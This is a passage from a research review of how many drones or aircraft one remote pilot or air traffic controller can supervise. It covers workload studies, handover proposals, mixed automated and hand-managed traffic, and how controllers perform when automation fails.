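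The result is consistent with the capacity models, which depend on how much attention each agent needs as well as on the number of agents. Suppose each drone needs one minute of the pilot's time in every ten hours of flight. The fan-out is then 600, and going from 27 drones to 76 raises the offered load from 0.045 to 0.13, an increase that could easily be hard to detect among the pilot's other tasks. If each drone instead needed a minute every hour, 76 drones would produce a load of 1.27, more than one person can serve. Wing's pilots had an easy job because the drones hardly ever needed help, and the experiment included nothing that would make them need it. If a fault left 20 drones unable to land by themselves and each took the pilot a minute to bring down, the last would wait 19 minutes for help.

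Adams and colleagues planned a second phase around factors they expect to affect performance, such as the size of the area, its geography and how densely drones fill it. Their examples do not include a drone fault, which would test the limits of this kind of supervision more directly.

### Smaller fleets that ask more of the pilot

*Drones for disaster response*, from the same Oregon State University group, describes a simulation in which certified pilots supervised only four large drones fighting a wildfire. The pilots had to give each drone commands, watch for other aircraft and answer radio instructions from the person coordinating the operation. They managed this even in complex situations, but did worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two arrived at the same time from distant places.

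Two crewed aircraft far apart had caused Wing's pilots little trouble, but the wildfire pilots had to act while they kept talking on the radio. Adams similarly told the drone specialists at the meeting Aptima recorded that the need to communicate affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did.

NASA's Langley Research Center studied the increase from four aircraft to ten. According to the magazine Aerospace America, operators who saw static mock-ups of a ten-vehicle display expected to pay significantly less attention to the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that managing ten aircraft would be a fundamentally different task and would probably require a new interface. They also found that operators could focus on only one problem at a time, so the display had to make critical information easy to reach. The concerns about ten vehicles are weaker evidence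 than the response times in Monk's simulation because they are based on static images.

In the most recent test, Wisk (2026), Boeing's air-taxi company, ran a simulation with NASA in which one supervisor managed three autonomous aircraft on instrument routes near San Francisco. Air traffic controllers spoke to the supervisor and used their existing tools. The scenarios included normal flights and several kinds of contingency, and the teams recorded response times, delays in completing tasks, situation awareness and workload.

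Wisk says the simulation supports the feasibility of one supervisor for three aircraft, but its announcement includes no results, no number of participants, and no indication of whether more than one aircraft ever had a problem at the same time. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026) reports that Wisk considers this ratio essential to making air taxis affordable, so the company has a strong commercial interest in showing that it works.

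### How often several aircraft failed together

None of these studies reports making two or more aircraft malfunction at the same time. In two of them, however, several aircraft needed the pilot at the same time for other reasons. Monk and colleagues gave pilots two simultaneous conflicts, and Sadler and colleagues used a single closure to divert a varying number of drones. *Streamlining Tactical Operator Handoffs During Multi-Vehicle Applications*, by Chandarana, Sadler and colleagues, varied the number of contingencies for pilots who could pass aircraft to each other. Cummings and Mitchell presented up to three events within a minute, but these included new orders and new dangers as well as faults.

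A malfunction adds work that a conflict or a closure does not, because the pilot has to find out what is wrong and may not know whether a second aircraft has the same fault. These experiments therefore cannot show how long a pilot takes to diagnose several faulty aircraft, or whether the fifth diagnosis is slower than the first. A model of stability needs the rate of diagnosis to predict whether a backlog will clear. Monk's results suggest that the pilot would give normal aircraft much less attention while diagnosing faults, but the drones in that study could circle indefinitely without harm.

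### What remote pilots propose when one person has too much

The obvious remedy is to hand some aircraft to a colleague. Wolter and Davikoff, in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, collected proposals for doing this with large cargo drones. Three airline or other commercial pilots, three remote pilots, a flight dispatcher and six air traffic controllers discussed 25 imagined scenarios online over eight days in 2022, in sessions run by NASA researchers. Their answers are expert opinion about a kind of operation that did not yet exist.

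The experts thought that the person receiving an aircraft should know the airspace and have attention to spare. Software could track each pilot's workload and suggest candidates, who would review the flight before accepting it. They also wanted pilots who cover the same region to sit together, so that each would already know the local weather and traffic. Keeping pilots on standby got little support, because it would undo the savings from having fewer pilots than aircraft.

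The pilots mostly preferred to keep the aircraft in trouble and hand the normal ones to a colleague. A colleague needs longer to understand an aircraft with a problem, and an emergency leaves little time for explanations. They made an exception for busy airspace. If a normal aircraft is approaching a crowded airport while the troubled one is cruising, the pilot may do better to keep the normal one and hand over the other.

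NASA Langley plans to do the opposite and pass on the aircraft in trouble. According to Aptima, the plan also considers whether the tasks required are quick or need sustained attention. The better choice probably depends on how many aircraft the pilot has. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to brief a colleague on a normal aircraft and 90 seconds on one in trouble. A pilot with three aircraft can pass on the two normal ones in 40 seconds. A pilot with nine would need 160 seconds to pass on the eight normal ones, so passing on the one in trouble would be quicker. Wolter and Davikoff's experts started from examples with at most five aircraft per pilot, which may help explain their preference.

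For planned handovers, the experts suggested quiet moments near the boundary between two controllers' sectors, before the aircraft first contacts the next controller. Unplanned handovers should happen before the pilot is overloaded, and dispatchers could help by warning of bad weather or a runway closure. Software could fill in a checklist with the aircraft's position, clearances and faults, which the pilots would then verify. A colleague could also take over a few demanding tasks instead of the whole aircraft. The experts did not agree on when legal responsibility should pass from one pilot to the other.

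In Lacher's set of ideas for flying with less help from air traffic control, the emergency fallback is for the operator to hand over every aircraft except one, which then has a dedicated pilot. An aircraft that suddenly needs detailed spoken instructions would be a natural candidate for this, because radio conversations with controllers are hard to combine across many aircraft. Lacher presents the fallback as an idea for further study, without recommending it.

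Chandarana and colleagues tested letting pilots temporarily hand over aircraft to each other, either by hand or with a tool that made it easy to select and group aircraft. Pilots made more handovers when there were more contingencies and when they had the tool. They also felt more comfortable with the tool and continued to complete secondary tasks during contingencies.

Grouping affects the choice between the two proposals because keeping the troubled aircraft becomes practical in a larger fleet if the pilot can hand over eight normal ones in one step. But the tool also made pilots feel that they could take longer to resolve a contingency. This may improve decisions when one aircraft is in trouble and lengthen waits when several are. The reported results show that people will use handovers under load, but not whether the aircraft in trouble got help any sooner.

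Seating pilots by region makes it less likely that a colleague will be free to help in a regional emergency such as a storm, because the people who know the airspace well enough to take over an aircraft are dealing with the same emergency.

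## Air traffic controllers: does workload rise smoothly or jump?

The drone experiments compared at most three fleet sizes each, too few to tell a steady rise in workload from a sudden one. Researchers have tested en-route air traffic controllers at many more levels of traffic. A controller keeps the aircraft in one sector a safe distance apart, normally five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and moves them through without needless delay. To do this, the controller spots aircraft on converging paths, changes their altitudes, speeds or routes, and puts arrivals in order.

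Researchers have probably measured air traffic control more closely than any other job in which one person looks after many moving vehicles. The Transportation Research Board's *Air Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain* reviews a decade of work, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, on a model of how long controllers spend on their tasks.

The aircraft that controllers direct have pilots, who keep flying if the controller is slow to answer, so the number of aircraft a controller can handle doesn't apply to drones. But workload might rise in the same way, smoothly or in a jump, for someone supervising drones.

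### From moderate to unmanageable

Lee, Mercer and colleagues (2005), in *A Non-Linear Relationship Between Controller Workload, Task Load, and Traffic Density*, looked for the most traffic a controller could handle with advanced software tools. Two working controllers separately ran the same simulated sector. Two retired controllers or supervisors handled the surrounding airspace and helped judge the results.

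They used a staircase procedure, which psychologists developed for finding thresholds of perception. Each run lasted 30 to 40 minutes, with traffic building up for the first 15 and then staying level. Afterwards the group agreed on whether the controllers had coped. If the controllers could have handled more traffic, the next run had four more aircraft. If the traffic had been unmanageable, the next run had two fewer. They continued until they had found the maximum for that sector, then did the same for two other sectors.

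| Average aircraft in the busiest ten minutes | Moderate | Maximum | Unmanageable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardmore sector | 17.2 | 19.9 | 22.7 |
| Wichita Falls sector | 15.0 | 14.7 | 18.7 |
| Amarillo sector | – | 21 | 23 |

The participants agreed closely that workload becomes "unmanageable" when controllers lose the "flick", their word for having a picture of the traffic and a plan for it. After that, they can only react to problems instead of working ahead of them. One controller described being startled to notice an aircraft for the first time when it was already heading for another in the middle of the sector. Only a difference in altitude kept the two apart. The participants also said that a controller near the limit may feel fine until one more problem, even a simple request for a new altitude, puts them "down the tubes".

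This describes a workload cliff, but the aircraft counts are weaker evidence for one. In Ardmore, workload rose from moderate to maximum with 2.7 more aircraft and from maximum to unmanageable with another 2.8, which would fit a straight line just as well. Traffic increased by about a third between moderate and unmanageable workload. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these counts do not directly demonstrate a non-linear rise.

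The better evidence comes from a later simulation of the Amarillo sector, in which controllers rated their workload from 1 to 7 every five minutes. In four runs with very heavy traffic, ratings stayed low up to 16 aircraft and climbed steeply between 16 and 22. An S-shaped curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line or an exponential curve.

If the amount of work had also jumped, the controllers' actions should have shown it. In Ardmore, the number of instructions Lee and colleagues counted rose from 22 to 32 for one controller and from 32 to 40 for the other as traffic went from moderate to maximum. But the number hardly changed between maximum and unmanageable traffic, and in the other sectors it mostly rose by only one to five at each step. One controller also used on-screen memory aids much more than the other, yet the two generally agreed about the workload. Lee and colleagues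 call the task counts inconclusive, and they could not explain why moderate and maximum traffic in Wichita Falls involved almost the same number of aircraft.

### A straight line over a wider range

Hah, Willems and Phillips (2006), in *The Effect of Air Traffic Increase on Controller Workload*, found no jump between 14 and 38 aircraft. Their controllers worked in pairs, one at the radar position and one assisting, in scenarios with 21, 27 or 35 aircraft. Computer problems spoiled the data from two of the eight pairs. The remaining six radar controllers rated their workload from 1 to 10, and the best fit was

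rating = 0.306 × number of aircraft − 3.373.

This formula gives a rating of 3.1 for 21 aircraft and 7.3 for 35. A curved line did not fit significantly better, and an S-shaped one fitted worse. Hah and colleagues took a rating of 5 as the limit for safe planning and concluded that a pair with these tools could handle about 28 aircraft, a third more than the 21 in a typical busy sector.

They also criticised Lee's fuller analysis of the Amarillo ratings, which relied on three controllers and did not test whether the S-curve's better fit was due to chance. Their own study had only six pairs, and its data contain a hint of a bend. The straight line accounts for 52 percent of the variation in ratings over the whole range, but only 3 percent for traffic of up to 26 aircraft. A narrower range always weakens a correlation, but if the same line and the same scatter applied throughout, halving the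 spread of aircraft counts should have left about 21 percent. The ratings therefore probably rose less steeply in lighter traffic, although large differences between the pairs would have made a bend hard to detect.

The second controller may explain some of the disagreement, because an assistant can take on tasks that would otherwise overload the person at the radar. Lee's controllers had help only with the surrounding airspace. But an assistant seems more likely to delay a steep rise in workload than to prevent it, and Hah tested traffic levels well above those that Lee's controllers found unmanageable.

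The tools are a less convincing explanation. Both groups had decision aids and could send instructions to aircraft digitally, but every aircraft in Lee's simulation could receive them, compared with 70 percent in Hah's. Better tools should therefore have given Lee's controllers the smoother rise. The separation rules may matter more, because Hah's controllers had to keep aircraft only three miles apart instead of five, which leaves more room to manoeuvre.

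The rating scales could have biased the results in opposite directions. A scale from 1 to 7 favours an S-curve because ratings must flatten out at both ends. Hah's instructions described the chance of error as "steadily increasing" across the moderate ratings, which encourages people to report a gradual change. Some of Hah's controllers also gave low ratings with more than 30 aircraft even though they were having difficulty.

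Combining ratings from controllers with different limits can also make sudden jumps look like a steady rise. Suppose six controllers each rate their workload at 2 below a personal traffic limit and at 8 once they reach it. If their limits are 18, 21, 24, 27, 30 and 33 aircraft, their average rating rises by one point for every three aircraft. That is 0.33 per aircraft, close to Hah's 0.306, although each controller's workload jumps. Hah and colleagues plotted the pairs separately but did not report a fit for each, so their combined result may hide similar jumps.

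A planner who used the group's line would then set the wrong limit for almost everyone. At 25 aircraft, the average rating in this example is 5, but three controllers are already overloaded and three are comfortable.

Aircraft counts may also be a poor measure of the work, because a controller has to keep pairs of aircraft apart. Going from 17 aircraft to 23 raises traffic by about a third but nearly doubles the number of pairs, from 136 to 253, so workload could accelerate without any threshold. Most pairs never come near each other, so *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) counts only those that a controller must monitor or separate. In a busy sector above London, forecasts built on these pairs had a correlation of 0.68 with the number that occurred, compared with 0.55 for a standard traffic forecast. This suggests that they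 are a better measure of demand, but the comparison did not include controllers' ratings, so it does not show how workload responds to demand.

### A sick passenger in light and heavy traffic

All these runs varied the amount of traffic. Fürstenau and Radüntz (2021), in *Power law model for subjective mental workload*, also varied whether one aircraft had a problem. They simulated an approach sector, where controllers guide aircraft towards an airport, rather than en-route control. The 21 participants were 13 approach controllers, three tower controllers and five qualified employees of the German Aerospace Center.

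Each participant worked with 25, 35, 45 and 55 aircraft an hour, once with ordinary traffic and once with a sick passenger on one aircraft, whose pilot asked for priority after ten minutes. Every five minutes they rated their workload from 1 (underused) to 5 (excessive).

| Average workload rating | 25 per hour | 35 per hour | 45 per hour | 55 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 1.92 | 2.45 | 2.88 | 3.37 |
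| With a sick passenger | 1.92 | 2.44 | 3.04 | 3.59 |

The request made no difference to ratings in light traffic and raised them by about a fifth of a point in the heaviest. Fürstenau and Radüntz fitted a curve to each row and found that the two curves crossed at 31.2 aircraft an hour, which they treat as a critical value. Above it, ratings rose faster with traffic when there was a sick passenger. But neither row jumps at that point, and both are close to straight lines. The emergency itself probably had a larger effect than the table shows, because the averages include the ten minutes before the request.

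The power law in the title connects workload ratings with radio calls. If I is the rating, R is the controller's calls per hour and 400 is the estimated maximum number of calls, the fitted relation is

I/(5 − I) = (1/k) × [(400 + R)/(400 − R)]^γ.

For ordinary traffic, k is 4 and the exponent γ is 0.79. With a sick passenger, k is 5.3 and γ is 1.03. At 300 calls an hour, the formula gives a workload rating of 2.7 for ordinary traffic and 2.9 with a sick passenger. At 350 calls, the ratings are 3.4 and 3.8. So at the same call rate, workload was higher when one aircraft needed priority, and the gap widened as the controller got busier.

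This suggests that how much one off-nominal agent adds to a fleet supervisor's workload depends on how much other work the supervisor has. In the twelve-agent example, each degraded agent raised the offered load by the same amount, which may be too optimistic for a busy supervisor. However, the experiment included only one emergency at a time, so it didn't measure what a second would add.

Controllers also made slightly fewer radio calls when a flight had a sick passenger than they did with the same amount of traffic and no emergency. Fürstenau and Radüntz think the controllers simplified their handling of the other aircraft to free attention for the emergency.

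### Cheaper methods, until none is left

This explanation goes back to the French researcher Jean-Claude Sperandio, who argued in *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load* (1978) that as traffic grows, controllers turn to less demanding procedures and relax some of their own standards. In light traffic, approach controllers gave aircraft individual directions, altitudes and speeds, using what they knew about each aircraft's performance. In heavy traffic, they put most aircraft on standard routes in a single sequence so they could concentrate on the one at the front.

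The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) describes other ways to reduce the load. Controllers can drop less important tasks, increase the spacing between aircraft, put them in holding patterns or keep them out of the sector. They can also ask a colleague to take over a task. In an earlier study, Sperandio found that controllers responded to an unexpected increase in traffic by spending less time on each aircraft. Controllers therefore work faster under load at first, whereas the supervisor in the fluid model only slows down.

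These changes can hide an approaching overload. In an invented example, a controller has three methods and switches to a quicker one whenever work would otherwise fill more than 80 percent of their time.

| Method | Seconds of work per aircraft | Aircraft per hour at 80 percent busy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual routes | 120 | 24 |
| Partly standard routes | 90 | 32 |
| Standard routes only | 60 | 48 |

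Traffic can double from 24 to 48 aircraft an hour without the controller ever being more than 80 percent busy. The controller is equally busy at both levels, but at 24 has two quicker methods in reserve. At 48 none are left, so another 12 aircraft an hour would fill all the remaining time.

The low-effort method depends on everyone following the standard plan, so it is hard to use for off-nominal agents. Suppose a storm closes the standard routes while 48 aircraft an hour are arriving, and each now needs two minutes of individual directions. The controller then has 96 minutes of work per hour, an offered load of 1.6, with no increase in traffic. A common cause can thus make workload jump by removing the method that kept the traffic manageable. The same could happen to a drone pilot who relies on one command for the whole fleet, if a fault stops the drones from obeying it.

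### Feeling overloaded and performing worse

These experiments show that reported workload can rise steeply in heavy traffic, at least for some controllers, but not that performance collapses at the same point. Lee and Hah and their colleagues published no error counts by traffic level, and Lee's participants considered safety compromised once they had lost the flick, whether or not an error followed. A controller can also keep performance steady by working harder, which leaves less capacity for an emergency.

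Newer studies suggest that workload ratings can mislead in either direction. In *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues gave 18 licensed controllers three scenarios in a Swedish en-route sector. The scenarios had task loads of 142, 221 and 538 under an expert scoring system that assigned points for tasks such as accepting an aircraft or resolving a conflict. The controllers rated their workload on a ten-point scale, where 4 meant that they could cope only by taking measures that reduced capacity. No ratings reached 4 in the lightest scenario, but 0.45 percent did in the middle one and 19.9 percent did in the heaviest.

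Most ratings stayed at 3 or below even when the task load had nearly quadrupled. The controllers had almost 20 years of experience on average, so many may have coped. Lemetti and colleagues also suspect that some under-reported their workload to make a good impression. If either explanation is right, a supervisor's low rating is weak evidence of spare capacity, because the supervisor may have changed methods to cope or may be hiding strain.

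Controllers' ratings can also worsen without any visible failure. Hagl, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *Competent, Not Necessarily Confident*, tested 17 controllers from the Maastricht upper-airspace centre in sectors they were qualified for and in sectors they were not. In the unfamiliar sectors that software had predicted they could not handle, their average agreement that the work took strong mental effort rose from 2.79 to 4.06 on a six-point scale, and their self-rated awareness of the situation fell from 5.54 to 4.08 on the same scale. Heart-rate measurements showed no significant change in stress, and the controllers caused no safety events in any condition.

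This is encouraging for pooled supervision, in which people often take over agents they don't know. But each controller spent only about two hours in unfamiliar sectors, and safety events are rare. The controllers also felt significantly less able to keep up the work for a normal shift, and the runs, at about 40 minutes each, were too short to show whether they could.

Accident and incident records can't show how risky each level of traffic is unless we also know how many hours controllers spend at each. The National Research Council cites Canadian and American studies in which most controller errors happened in light or moderate traffic. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* describes attention failures in quiet periods as well as during sudden peaks. These findings seem to contradict the idea of a dangerous upper limit, but if 90 percent of working hours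 were quiet and produced 75 percent of the errors, an hour of heavy traffic would produce three times as many errors as a quiet one.

Control centres also limit the traffic in each sector, as *Human machine collaboration in en route operations* explains, to shed load before an overload develops. As a result, records of real operations contain few examples of what happens beyond the limit.

Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, measured errors directly in a much simpler task. Twenty-eight students without controller training chose speeds for aircraft entering a simulated sector, with short breaks between periods of continuous work. Their chance of making an error fitted

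0.235 + 0.136u,

where u is the share of time they had spent working since the start of the latest break. It rose from about 28 percent when u was one third to 36 percent when u was 0.9, with no sign of a threshold. Licensed controllers could not work with error rates anywhere near these, so the result is only a loose guide to how they would respond to overload.

Lee, Kolling and Lewis also cite a 1978 study of controllers by Schmidt, in which delays climbed rapidly once people were busy 65 to 75 percent of the time. Delays can rise steeply even if people don't get slower or less accurate. In the simplest queue, with one server and random arrivals and service times, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average length of a task, where u is the fraction of time the server is busy. The wait is one task length at 50 percent busy, 2.3 at 70 percent and nine at 90 percent. A supervisor working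 at a constant speed could therefore still leave an agent waiting too long.

*Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors* (Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the problem of several simultaneous failures. Twenty-four students trained for an hour and then managed simulated sectors with six or twelve aircraft. Workload ratings were higher with twelve. In the most complex scenario, two conflicts developed at once. Without intervention, two aircraft would come too close after 140 seconds, and a separate group of three would do so after 240 seconds.

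Only eight students prevented the simpler conflict, which involved two aircraft, while about half prevented the three-aircraft conflict. Those who failed to prevent the two-aircraft conflict had looked at the aircraft for 16 seconds on average, compared with 36 seconds for those who succeeded. In the three-aircraft conflict, the students who failed had looked for just as long as the others but gave an average of 0.7 instructions instead of 2.2. They had apparently seen the problem but not found a solution.

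The harder conflict may have drawn attention away from the simpler one, but the simpler one also left less time to react, and the students never faced it alone, which would have allowed a comparison. If the diagnosis is right, the two failures call for different help. Navia and colleagues propose an alert when someone hasn't noticed a conflict and a suggested solution when someone can't work out how to resolve it. More alarms would have helped little for the students who were already watching the three aircraft.

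## Air traffic simulations with automatic and hand-managed aircraft together

In mixed-mode operation, a controller manages only some of the aircraft in a sector, while software or the pilots keep the rest apart. In most of the experiments described so far, controllers managed every aircraft in their sector. NASA's Ames Research Center simulated mixed-mode operation several times between 2004 and 2012 because planners expected more air traffic than controllers could handle by hand.

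The researchers tried two designs. In self-separation, the pilots of equipped aircraft choose their own routes and use onboard software to stay clear of all other traffic, including the controller's aircraft. In ground-based automated separation, a computer on the ground predicts when two aircraft will come too close, works out a new route for one of them and sends it to that aircraft over a digital data link. The controller uses radio to handle the aircraft that lack the link. Chamberlain, Chartrand and colleagues compared the two designs on the same traffic, but in separate simulations.

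Controllers call a predicted close approach a conflict. If nobody prevents it, the result is a loss of separation.

### Aircraft that separate themselves

In *Impact of Free Maneuvering Aircraft on Ground-Side Operations in Mixed Airspace* (2005), Lee, Prevot and colleagues ran simulations of about an hour in which four controllers had one sector each and a fifth assisted. In the first condition, the controllers managed all the aircraft. In the second, the traffic was the same, but about a quarter of the aircraft kept their own separation from others. The third and fourth conditions added more self-separating aircraft while keeping the hand-managed traffic constant.

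| | All hand-managed | Mixed, same traffic | Mixed, heavier | Mixed, heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak aircraft, Amarillo sector | 26 | 26 | 35 | 44 |
| Peak aircraft, Ardmore sector | 22 | 22 | 32 | 43 |
| Mixed conflicts unresolved three minutes ahead | – | 28 | 54 | 88 |
| Losses of separation | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

At its busiest, the Amarillo sector held 44 aircraft, and the controller managed about 18 of them. Workload ratings were lower in all three mixed conditions than when controllers managed every aircraft, and they stayed nearly flat as self-separating traffic grew. Lee and colleagues found the steep workload curve for Amarillo in data from the same 2004 study, so a few more hand-managed aircraft raised workload more than 18 extra self-separating ones did.

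Controllers still found the heavier mixed traffic more complex, and they ranked the all-managed condition as the safest. The self-separating aircraft cluttered their screens and blocked routes they wanted to use. Pilots had to resolve any conflict with a hand-managed aircraft at least two minutes ahead, and controllers saw the conflict only if it was still unresolved three minutes ahead. Controllers thought this was too late to start making critical decisions, and they often couldn't tell whether the pilot was already acting.

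Pilots who each flew a single aircraft accounted for 15, 19 and 17 of these late conflicts in the three mixed conditions. Nearly all the increase came from support staff, who flew several aircraft at a time with software help. Their late conflicts rose from 13 to 35 and then 71. Heavier traffic meant more of these aircraft, but Lee and Prevot's team also blames limitations of the equipment and software used to fly them. The pattern fits the idea that someone flying many aircraft has too little time for each conflict, although the simulation was not designed to test it.

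The losses of separation are limited evidence because the count excludes the aircraft flown by support staff, which caused most of the late conflicts, and each loss had its own circumstances. Losses between two hand-managed aircraft did not increase, so the extra traffic apparently did not distract controllers from their main job.

The controllers also raised the problem that self-separating aircraft add no work only if the controller can ignore them, but a controller who ignores them is poorly prepared to help in an emergency. This problem applies to any mostly automatic fleet.

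### How many hand-managed aircraft were tolerable

In *Feasibility of Mixed Equipage Operations in the Same Airspace*, Kopardekar, Smith and colleagues tested how much mixed traffic one controller could manage with ground-based automation. Two controllers and two operations supervisors worked single sectors with 0, 15, 30 or 45 automated aircraft. At the time, one controller could manage at most about 15 aircraft in those sectors. The number of hand-managed aircraft rose from about 5 to 20 over 45 minutes, and a person acting as supervisor turned away new ones when the workload became too high.

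Afterwards, the participants and acting supervisors estimated how many hand-managed aircraft a controller could handle safely. The table gives their average estimates and the average events per run, with sector 90 first and sector 91 second.

| Automated aircraft | Hand-managed aircraft judged safe | Conflicts between the two kinds | Losses of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
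| 15 | 16 / 15 | 14 / 14 | 0.75 / 0 |
| 30 | 13 / 11 | 22 / 26 | 0.75 / 0.25 |
| 45 | 10 / 9 | 31 / 45 | 1.0 / 2.0 |

With 45 automated aircraft, controllers could tolerate nine or ten hand-managed ones, compared with 17 when there was no automated traffic. The sector could still hold about three times as many aircraft in total. Between 15 and 45 automated aircraft, the estimated number of hand-managed aircraft that controllers could tolerate fell by six in both sectors, or by one for every five automated aircraft added.

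Conflicts between automated and hand-managed aircraft were a major reason for the limit, because the controller had to resolve them. In sector 91, a controller faced 7 conflicts in 45 minutes without automated traffic and 52 with the most automated traffic, counting conflicts between two hand-managed aircraft. Denser traffic also left fewer free altitudes, and controllers in that sector used turns for 27 percent of their solutions with 45 automated aircraft, up from 7 percent with none.

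To turn an aircraft by radio, the controller gives two instructions, one to leave the route and one to rejoin it. Between the two, the software could not reliably predict the aircraft's path, so the controller had to watch it. The participants thought they could safely manage at most three aircraft that were off their planned path, climbing or descending. The number of aircraft that need close watching matters more than the total. Kopardekar and colleagues suggest that 12 hand-managed aircraft may be safe among 45 automated ones if they all follow known paths, but the situation may become uncontrollable if three of the 12 are turning, climbing or descending.

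Seventeen hand-managed aircraft is well below the 26 that one controller handled in Amarillo. All the aircraft in Lee and Prevot's simulation had data link, so controllers could send each a complete new route without using the radio, which shortens what the capacity models call interaction time. Kopardekar's team found that better ground software gave no major increase in capacity as long as controllers still had to give every instruction by voice.

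Load shedding also kept losses of separation down. In the heaviest traffic, the acting supervisors turned away an average of nearly ten aircraft per run in sector 91, some as early as the 22nd minute. With 15 automated aircraft, they turned none away until about the 42nd minute. Four participants are too few to determine the limit precisely, but the same decline appeared in both sectors.

These estimates also suggest what happens when some automated aircraft need manual control. Suppose a controller in sector 90 has 30 automated aircraft and 13 hand-managed ones, the most judged safe with that many automated aircraft. If the data link fails on five of the automated aircraft, the controller has 25 automated aircraft and 18 hand-managed ones. Interpolating between the estimates raises the safe number of hand-managed aircraft only to 14, so the controller has four too many. A sudden failure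 would probably be worse than this estimate suggests, because the participants had time to get to know their hand-managed aircraft as they entered the sector.

### Half automated, and who was responsible

Air traffic may be harder to manage when half of it is automated than when all or none of it is. In *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments* (August 2012), Mercer, Homola and colleagues simulated four stages of a gradual changeover. Between the first stage and the last, the share of aircraft with data link rose from none to all, and the planned limit per sector rose from 18 aircraft to 36. Five controllers worked adjacent sectors in six 40-minute runs at each stage.

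Of the 25 losses of separation in the simulation, 15 happened in the third stage, when half the aircraft had data link and the planned limit was 27 aircraft per sector. The fully automated stage had no more losses than the first, although it handled twice the traffic. Average workload on a six-point scale was nearly 3 in the first three stages and just under 2 in the last.

The division of responsibility, rather than the mixture of aircraft, may have caused the problems in the third stage. In that stage, controllers were responsible for keeping all the aircraft apart, and the software only advised them. In the fourth, the software resolved most conflicts itself and left the exceptions to the controllers. Mercer and colleagues ask whether the third stage would have gone better if the software had been responsible for the linked aircraft.

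Earlier experiments reviewed by Kopardekar's team support that idea. In one, controllers stayed responsible for aircraft that chose their own routes. Their workload was highest when 80 percent of the traffic did so, because they kept trying to guess what those aircraft would do next. In another, controllers were not responsible for such aircraft, and having many of them made no significant difference to performance.

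But a clear division of responsibility doesn't remove the danger. In Kopardekar's simulation, where the software handled its own aircraft, controllers with 15 automated aircraft lost separation about once every two hours of running a sector. The rate in Mercer's third stage was not very different, at about three losses every four hours, although Kopardekar's traffic was meant to push controllers to their limit. Mercer's team also ran the four stages in a fixed order, so practice may have improved results in the last one.

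The third stage had nearly as many predicted conflicts as the fourth, despite having far fewer aircraft. Mercer and colleagues suspect that controllers created some of the third-stage conflicts by moving aircraft out of one conflict and into another. If they are right, this feedback could sustain a backlog.

### Conflicts that come back to the controller

Even automation that works well leaves some decisions to people. Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues (2013), in *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team*, describe how this happened in the fully automated stage of the 2012 simulation. The software could display a conflict up to ten minutes ahead and send a solution to the aircraft once eight minutes or less remained. If every solution would have delayed an aircraft or changed its course too much, the software marked the conflict in yellow and left it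 to the controller. With three minutes left, it could suggest an emergency turn, and with two minutes left, it sent the turn unless the controller had blocked it.

Some controllers used this freedom to intervene often, while others mostly let the software work. This arrangement protected controllers more than the self-separation rules did, because the software still acted if a controller was too slow. But that protection depended on the software working, and the software returned only the conflicts it could not solve.

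Controllers may also notice less when the software makes mistakes. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. This last result covers only that conflict, but the aid was meant to catch such events.

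A student experiment found a similar effect when automation failed completely. According to General Aviation News (2009), Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. After the automation failed, those who had used higher levels were worse at detecting collisions. She attributed this to people relying too much on the automation and losing track of the decisions. Professional controllers might do better, but their traffic would also be far more complicated.

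### Traffic that only automation can handle

The greater difficulty is that when a sector can safely hold more aircraft only because of automation, a controller may not be able to manage them once the automation fails, as Edwards and Lee point out in *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*. The controller also knows least about the traffic at that moment and needs time to understand it.

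Operators have good reasons to use the extra capacity. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists efficiency, including possible savings in cost and staff, among the main pressures for automation. A centre that installed automation without raising traffic above manual levels would be safer if the system failed, but it would give up much of the benefit.

*Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) compares three ways of resolving conflicts between aircraft. Nine people, including four retired controllers, resolved conflicts in two combined sectors for 30 minutes at a time. In one set of runs they worked by hand with a route-planning tool, and in another they used software that also suggested solutions. In a third set, the software worked alone.

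| Aircraft present | Planned conflicts per run | Losses by hand | Losses with suggestions | Losses with software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 | 6 to 8 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| About 60 | About 32 | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| About 90 | 61 or 73 | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.50 |

Homola made the number of conflicts rise with the square of the traffic, so tripling the traffic produced about nine times as many conflicts. At the highest level, people working by hand lost separation almost once a minute. One retired controller gave up during both manual runs at that level, and the averages leave out that person's results.

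These figures give a rough estimate of the offered load. If every loss came from a planned conflict, people working by hand in the heaviest traffic prevented about 39 of 67 conflicts, or one every 46 seconds. At that pace, the offered load is 0.18 with 30 aircraft, 0.82 with 60 and 1.7 with 90, so someone who coped fairly well with 60 aircraft would be far past the limit with 90.

In some ways the experiment was easier than a real failure. The participants had no other duties, the software still detected every conflict up to 12 minutes ahead, and they knew from the start of each run that they would be working by hand. On the other hand, five of the nine had never been controllers. The software alone also lost separation 3.5 times per run in the heaviest traffic. That would be unacceptable in service, so this version was not ready for such traffic even without a failure.

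### Reducing traffic before a person has to manage it

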